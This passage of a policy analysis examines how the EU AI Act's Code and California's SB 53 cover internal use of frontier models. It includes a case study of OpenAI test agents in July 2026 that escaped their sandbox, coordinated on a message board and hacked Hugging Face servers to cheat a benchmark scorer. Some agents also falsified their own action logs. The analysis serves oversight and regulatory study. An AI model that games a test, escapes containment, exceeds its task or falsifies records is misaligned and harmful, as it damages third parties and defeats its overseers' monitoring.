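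The AI Office has the same powers over a provider that hasn't signed the Code as over a signatory, but it has no agreed list to check that provider's compliance against, so it must judge whatever proof the provider offers. A signatory's Framework and Model Reports contain detailed commitments that the Office can compare with what the company did. This may be the Code's main practical benefit for internal use, since a provider that hasn't signed hasn't committed to describing how it uses its models in research.

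Outsiders learn much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had gone a little further and outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

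### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and require a provider to reduce risks or to withdraw or recall a model. It can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office reserves all these powers for cases where technical talks are not enough.

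The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that one subject of the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. That question concerns what happens inside the company and closely matches the Code's requirement for sandboxes.

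The panel met that day to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to systemic risks. They include Charlotte Stix, lead author of Apollo Research's report on internal use, and three of the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung. The Office therefore has access to people who understand the problem and know what the drafters intended, which could matter if it has to interpret Measure 4.2.

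The Commission's tone has also sharpened. After further incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that providers should get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (roughly "EU threatens AI providers with model recalls"), notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

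A recall would have little effect on Model B, because a company cannot withdraw from the market a model that nobody outside can use, and restricting its availability in the EU would leave it running in California. The useful powers for an internal model are those to demand information, evaluate the model and require safeguards, but it is unclear how far they extend. Soares (2026) asked several experts about this in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers exist and that the Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise. But he described the power to restrict or recall as applying to models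 on the EU market, so his answer leaves open what the Office could do about a model used only in-house.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code and spelling out which safeguards regulators could require. These might include limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. For an internal agent, such limits would help more than a recall. The Office could impose them under its power to require risk reduction, if the Act covers the model.

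The AI Office seems to have handled an earlier incident cautiously. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing code. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (roughly "OpenAI did not report a safety incident") reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. The Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, which may explain why the Office kept talking to OpenAI.

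Staffing is another limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but 40 people would have a lot to read if more than 30 providers answered their questions in full.

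Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, so it does not have to rely entirely on what companies choose to send. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. An employee may be the most likely person to tell the Office that a model like Model B exists.

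## What California's SB 53 asks of a developer using its own model

SB 53 applies to a company once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases one. The company behind Models A and B came under the law when it began its first training run above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Computing that a developer adds after the original training run also counts. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, even if only the company's own staff ever use it.

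A developer comes under SB 53 slightly before its model does. The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take to the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the model counts as a frontier model only after passing that threshold. Staff who use an early snapshot may therefore not yet be using a frontier model, and the duties on internal use may not yet cover their work. A model that will take 10^27 operations to train passes the threshold a tenth of the way through training.

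Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have duties specific to internal use. A smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report when it deploys a model. It also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. But the section on penalties covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that section.

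Revenue is an odd test for internal use, because a company could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model, use it only for research and have almost no sales. It would then owe the state no framework and no summaries. Affiliates' revenue counts, so the research arm of a large group can meet the threshold. But an affiliate must control the developer, be under its control or share a controlling owner, so a minority investor's revenue is excluded. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while narrowing the bill to meet objections. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

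### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must apply to all the company's frontier models, released or not, and describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Three of the ten matters directly concern models inside the company.

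Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, as part of deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads this as requiring the company to explain which assessments and safeguards it has in place before extensive internal use and why it believes they are adequate. The section's wording is a little weaker, since a company must describe its method of review but need not publish the result for a particular model.

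SB 53 does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the number of agents, the hours of use or the importance of the work. Suppose 3,000 employees use Model B to polish their emails, while four researchers let agents running on it change the training code for the next model. The emails are the more extensive use in the ordinary sense, but the agents are far more likely to cause a loss of control. Internal use also tends to grow gradually, so a company can begin with a few testers and add a team every week without anyone deciding to use the model extensively. A framework could solve this by naming an event that triggers the review, such as the first time an agent gets access to the training cluster, but the statute doesn't require it to.

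Section 22757.12(a)(10) does not depend on that word. It requires the framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. This provision covers the four researchers' agents from their first day. However, the definition of catastrophic risk sets a high threshold, so a company has no duty to describe how it handles an agent that evades its monitoring but could not foreseeably contribute to a disaster.

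Section 22757.12(a)(7) requires the framework to describe the security practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The Code's definition of insider threats can include a hostile AI model, but SB 53 has no such definition. "Parties" most naturally means people and organisations, so a company could comply while planning only for spies and disgruntled employees. On that reading, an agent that copies its own weights would have to be covered under (a)(10), as a model circumventing oversight.

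These provisions specify the subjects a developer must address but let the developer set the standard. The Assembly committee said the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that view, a company could comply while coming close to writing that it does very little. A court might reject a framework that left a subject almost empty, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. But a short, general answer on each subject would probably be enough.

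SB 53 also doesn't require an outsider to check whether the company follows its framework. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the statute sets no minimum for their work. A company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn about a weaker rule for internal use until a month after the company adopts it.

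Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, defends this flexibility because companies hold much of the technical expertise and AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule could soon lock in a bad practice. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. This is reasonable for released models, which outsiders can test, but verification of internal models depends almost entirely on what a company sends to the state.

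### Summaries for the Office of Emergency Services

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing, but the statute does not define "reasonable" or give OES the power to reject a schedule.

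The reporting duty covers "any" assessment, so a company that has made none does not breach it by sending nothing. The company may still breach its own framework, which it must follow and which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use. How often OES receives a summary therefore depends on how often the framework requires an assessment. If it requires one a year, OES could receive one summary and then nothing for three quarters, even under a quarterly schedule.

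SB 53 also does not list what the summary must contain. A company need not name the model, describe its agents' permissions or report how its monitoring performed in tests. OES cannot demand the full assessment, and the company has no general duty under the statute to keep it. SB 53 requires OES to review the critical safety incident reports that developers submit, but not the summaries.

Quarterly summaries work better for a model that stays inside the company for years than for one that will soon be sold. A developer could start using a model internally just after sending one summary and begin selling it two months later, before the next summary is due. OES would then learn about the risks of the model's internal use only after the public could buy it.

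METR (2025) published an example framework, drawing on both SB 53 and the Code, that companies could use to give this duty more substance. It includes internal use risk reports as a separate kind of document from the reports on models for the market. A company that adopted a section like this on internal use would have to produce the assessments that it then summarised for OES.

OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern has some merit, because a frank summary might explain exactly how an agent got past the company's monitoring. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure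 of internal-use assessments, but legislators removed that requirement in the same round of changes that removed the audits.

The summaries are also largely confidential within the government. SB 53 expressly allows the Attorney General and OES to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the Legislature, the Governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. From January 2027, OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the report need not even include the number of companies that sent a summary. The statute also has no express rule for sending summaries to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over them.

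### What holds a developer to its word

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Suppose the company's framework requires a safety committee to approve any model before more than 100 employees use it. If 500 employees are using Model B in April and the committee has never met, the company has broken state law, even though the law itself does not require a committee.

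The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Legislators cut the maximum for each violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that just qualifies as large. A fine under the AI Act can reach 3% of turnover. SB 53 also doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that used Model B for 200 days without the review it had promised may have committed one violation or 200, so its maximum penalty could be $1 million or $200 million.

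SB 53 provides for monetary penalties but not for an order to stop using a model internally, even temporarily while officials investigate. Other California laws still apply, because SB 53's duties add to existing ones.

The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to publish. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not confined to public statements, so it covers a summary sent to OES that hides an obvious danger. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, even if they turn out to be wrong. It does little to stop a company from staying silent about Model B, because it covers only statements.

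Under these rules, the more precisely a company describes its checks on internal use, the more easily the Attorney General can show that it skipped one. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend phrases like "where appropriate". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that SB 53 holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough. This criticism is stronger for internal use than for released models, because outsiders can see nothing to compare with a vague commitment about Model B.

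Whistleblowers could fill part of that gap. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this and may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

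If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's lawyers.

The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with Model B and notices something alarming may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the provision. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but whether there is a violation to report can depend on how the company wrote its framework. If the framework promises a review before extensive internal use, an engineer can report a missing review as a violation of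 SB 53, but with a vaguer framework the engineer may have only a concern to report. SB 53 also leaves OES off its list of recipients for protected disclosures, although OES receives the summaries.

### Internal use in three published frameworks

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic handle internal use quite differently, which is what one would expect when each company writes its own standard.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "high-risk internal deployments" as use by Google employees that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Once a model reaches certain thresholds for AI research or stealth, a governance body at Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before any such use begins. Classifying use by the kind of work is a better test of "extensively" than a headcount, because it would cover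 four researchers with powerful agents and exclude 3,000 people editing emails.

The stealth threshold is the most relevant to loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without additional safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then does periodic assessments that consider high-risk internal use. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

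This arrangement has two gaps. First, Google promises its main assessment of a model's dangerous abilities before the first *external* deployment, but the review of internal use depends partly on knowing those abilities, which Google may not test until later. Google says it also runs its risk process on various versions of a model during development, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Second, a model reaches the threshold for accelerating AI research when it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, which can happen only after internal use has had that effect.

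Google treats misuse by people more lightly. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Google with adding coverage of internal deployment but noted that it remained unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

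OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the Code. It commits OpenAI to much less on internal use. Its assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but the framework does not specify which cases. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, where applicable. If the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model, but the framework does not expressly require staff to stop using it.

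OpenAI describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk. A model in the lowest tier can finish well-defined coding tasks and may underperform slightly when told to. A model in the middle tier works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. These tiers would be useful dividing lines for internal use, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except for risks from AI self-improvement, and it attaches no rule about staff access to any of them. Its security promises are firmer, and include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person's approval for access, and running models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

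Anthropic covers the subject in two documents, one binding and one voluntary. In December 2025, it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said it would use for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets tiers for a model's abilities. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice.

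Much of what Anthropic publicly discloses about its internal use of models is voluntary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, the review before staff start using a model, and the monitoring of that use, including software that blocks actions as agents attempt them. The report also argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use than from internal use. If that is true of Anthropic's models, a law that requires most public disclosure at release focuses on the less dangerous use for these risks.

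SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework, so abandoning a promise in the voluntary policy would not by itself be a violation unless the compliance framework contained the same promise or Anthropic misled somebody about what it was doing. The law also requires Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the compliance framework, but it does not require this for the voluntary policy. Anthropic has amended the voluntary policy since February and chose to publish the changes in the August report, including a new threshold for the automation of AI research.

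### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the complaint concerns three releases after the framework came out in May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published no risk tier for any of them in any of the framework's four categories, which include loss of control.

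OpenAI had evaluated the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. The omission was uncomfortable because OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier that its models had escaped a test environment. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under the law companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

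OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

That reply doesn't answer the complaint very well. OpenAI presents the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so the company must comply with it. If OpenAI used that framework to assess the risk of losing control of GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to provide a summary of the assessment and its results when the model went on sale. If OpenAI made no such assessment, it would have to explain why, since the framework lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability the company "currently" estimates.

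OpenAI has a better defence in the wording of its framework, which says the company uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and never explicitly promises to publish a tier for every model. So the missing tiers alone may not be a violation. The missing account of loss of control is harder to excuse, because the statute requires developers to summarise their assessments and OpenAI cannot qualify that duty.

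OpenAI had already relied on loose wording in February, when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over whether the model's high cyber risk required extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued that its Preparedness Framework required them only when a model with such risk could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026).

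The Midas Project could make both complaints by comparing public documents, because the models were on sale and OpenAI had published reports on them. Nobody outside the company could make such a comparison for Model B, because summaries of its assessments, if there are any, go only to OES. The Midas Project also cannot sue for penalties itself.

### What OES and the public learn about Models A and B

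Suppose the company has published its framework and sends OES a summary at the end of each quarter.

| Date | What OES receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January | Nothing about either model | The framework, which need not name any model |
| 1 January: staff start using Model A | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 March: staff start using Model B | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of A or B | Nothing |
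| 30 June | Next summary, on the same condition | Nothing |
| 1 July: Model A goes on sale | Nothing new | Transparency report on Model A |
| 30 September and 31 December | Further summaries, which still cover staff use of both models | Nothing about Model B |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Incident report | Nothing at the time; anonymised information in the yearly report |

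OES could therefore learn about Model B on 31 March, when the EU AI Office might know nothing about it. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the state before its staff start using a model. A company that persuaded itself that a yearly schedule was reasonable could send its first summary on 31 December, six months after Model A's release.

The transparency report of 1 July must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from Model A, their results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. It is unclear whether this includes assessments of Model A's six months of internal use. The wording covers any assessment of catastrophic risk that the company made under its framework, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from the developer's own use. But legislators deliberately removed assessments of models in internal use from the bill's public reporting requirements.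 One way to reconcile the two is to read that change as protecting models like Model B, which nobody outside the company can use, and not the earlier history of a model now on sale. A company that disagreed would probably leave out the internal months and wait for the Attorney General to object.

Either way, the company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is SB 53's only rule on keeping documents, and it does not cover Model B, because the company publishes nothing about that model and so has nothing to redact.

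Model B can be used in a product without being released to the public. If it checks the answers of the company's customer-service assistant, the AI Act almost certainly covers it. But customers arguably never get Model B itself, so the company has not deployed it under SB 53 and would not have to publish a transparency report on it, though the rules on internal use would still apply. The same is true if the company trains a smaller model on Model B's answers and sells that. If training the smaller model took only 3 × 10^25 operations, it would not be a frontier model, and the company could sell it without publishing anything about either model.

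### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, which Ziosi describes as inspired by SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that each includes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They may still treat internal use differently, because a state can require a framework and incident reports without covering models that only staff use. California's coverage of internal use depends on three items in a list of ten and one sentence about summaries. A company subject to all three laws must meet California's duties whatever the other two require, because its framework must cover all its frontier models and SB 53 makes no exception for those its staff use in New York or Chicago.

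## The July 2026 OpenAI incident under the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in-house left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, so the incident is a real counterpart to Model B. SB 53 and the Code both have rules on reporting incidents, but SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this one. Whether the EU rules required a report depends largely on a second model that OpenAI was already selling.

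### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but let all of them install software from a shared internal service. On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through this service and began leaving messages there for one another.

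According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and obtained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They got from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products, and the published accounts mention no injuries.

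OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

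The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They assumed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

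METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report, so most of the evidence on earlier warning signs comes from the company itself.

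### The warning signs and the disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
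| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; responders find the administrator-level compromise |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after rebuilding the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
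| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure leads the company to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents had therefore been finding ways out for about six weeks before the attack. The team that noticed in late May did not get word to the people who handled the July failure, and those people did not understand what the message board meant. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that similar incidents were not new inside the company.

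Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it made the connection on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. Until then, it had approached Hugging Face only as a possible victim.

OpenAI now claims that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning, which did not run on the tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company improved the monitors with the hindsight of its investigation, which makes the claim weaker evidence.

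The incident fits METR's conclusion from the spring that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation. Once OpenAI was investigating, it found its agents' part in the attack within a day. But for eleven days nobody was looking, which gave the agents time to get onto the internet, carry out the whole attack and turn back to OpenAI's own systems.

### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

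A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties cover both released and unreleased models. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, and both models very probably took more than 10^26 operations to train.

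One of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if any of these results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI reports no theft of weights, although its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. Even if the agents had copied the research model to a server abroad, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this heading until the copying led to death or injury. A company usually discovers a theft well before anyone uses what was stolen, so this condition delays the report until after it would help most.

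Another kind of reportable incident is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The July attack involved conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell far short of the threshold. Even at an implausible $1 million per server, repairing the 41 servers would have cost about 4% of the required $1 billion. The attack may well be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because agents able to do this to Hugging Face might do it to a power company. Under this category, though, a developer has to report a catastrophe only after it has happened.

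SB 53 also requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, since for days it did not know what they were doing or where, but no one was injured. Luck had a lot to do with that, because the agents chose Hugging Face for the test material it seemed to host. If a hospital had stored the same material and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the same conduct.

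OpenAI's incident comes closest to the remaining kind, which requires no injury. This kind covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some of the agents' conduct was deceptive. METR found that agents researched how to alter or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Falsifying transcripts undermines monitoring even if, as OpenAI could argue, the agents were trying to fool a scorer that only measures performance, because staff and monitoring software would read the same transcripts to find out what an agent had done. It is harder to call the escape itself deceptive.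 Some agents used forged credentials, and a court would have to decide whether deceiving the developer's computers counts as deceiving the developer.

OpenAI could also rely on the exception for evaluations, since the agents were taking a test. But "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym elicits the hacking of a particular piece of target software, and OpenAI itself called the agents' actions unintended. On this narrow reading, developers need not file a report each time a model lies in an experiment designed to tempt it to lie. A broader reading would cover everything that happens during a test of dangerous abilities. It has some appeal, because a company that asks a model to hack should expect it sometimes to hack the wrong target, but it would let a developer exempt much of its riskiest work by calling it an evaluation. Neither reading would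 exempt what agents did in May during ordinary training, such as trying to get past restrictions to finish a spreadsheet, though that was not obviously deceptive.

The case for reporting is weakest on the condition about increased catastrophic risk, because the statute requires the deception itself to demonstrate that risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed, which suggests increased risk, but most of this evidence comes from the agents' hacking. The falsified records were few, and they do not explain why OpenAI missed the attack. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the condition is met.

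If the deception was reportable, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, the report would have been due by 4 August. But the METR and Redwood investigators first arrived on 29 July, so OpenAI could plausibly say it learned about the falsified transcripts around then and had until mid-August. SB 53 also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If an on-call engineer's knowledge is enough, OpenAI discovered a good deal on 27 June.

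### The state's answer and Wiener's criticism

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That position is easy to defend for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is more debatable for the fourth kind, deception, for which the statute requires no harm. METR published its evidence of falsified records on 26 August, two weeks before Pho's article.

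Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, told Booth that the reporting threshold is so high that companies will report "only the most grievous incidents". Booth wrote that companies must disclose only incidents that risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This is a little too simple, since a single injury can be enough, but that would have made no difference in July. New York's law has the same problem, according to its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores. He wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, but the version the governor signed after industry lobbying does not.

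Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that Newsom was wrong to sign the narrower law instead of the original. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, even if no one was hurt, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

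Wiener's criticism is therefore strong, though SB 1047 would not have settled everything. OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on a company that hosts AI models did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties. But the argument would have been about the right subject, how dangerous the event showed the models to be, whereas under SB 53 it mostly ends once everyone agrees that nobody was injured.

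### Whether a test counts as internal use

Under the definition Kwon and Casper use, a model is in internal use when it does work for the company, which does not include completing a benchmark. The July agents wrote no code for OpenAI's products and ran no experiments on its behalf. The research model was in internal use because a small number of staff used it for research, but the attack happened while OpenAI was testing it.

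The distinction hardly matters for reporting a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires developers to report any such incident involving their frontier models, and the report to OES must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk covers development as well as use.

Whether testing counts as internal use matters more for the company's framework and its quarterly summaries to OES, because the provisions on both refer to catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that did not count testing could leave its cyber evaluations out of both. The better reading is that testing counts. SB 53 addresses models that circumvent oversight inside the company, and a company that runs a model on its own computers is using it in the ordinary sense of the word. Where the Legislature wanted to treat evaluation separately, as in the definition of "deploy",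 it did so expressly. The Code avoids the problem in most places by covering a model's development as well as its use.

OpenAI similarly separated testing from internal use in practice, and its protections were weaker for testing. Its monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on staff use of coding agents, and an employee told Booth that the company does not monitor models under evaluation by default. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its sandbox. That model was in ordinary internal use. A rule that covered it but not the ExploitGym agents would have missed the worse of the two incidents.

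### The EU rules

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

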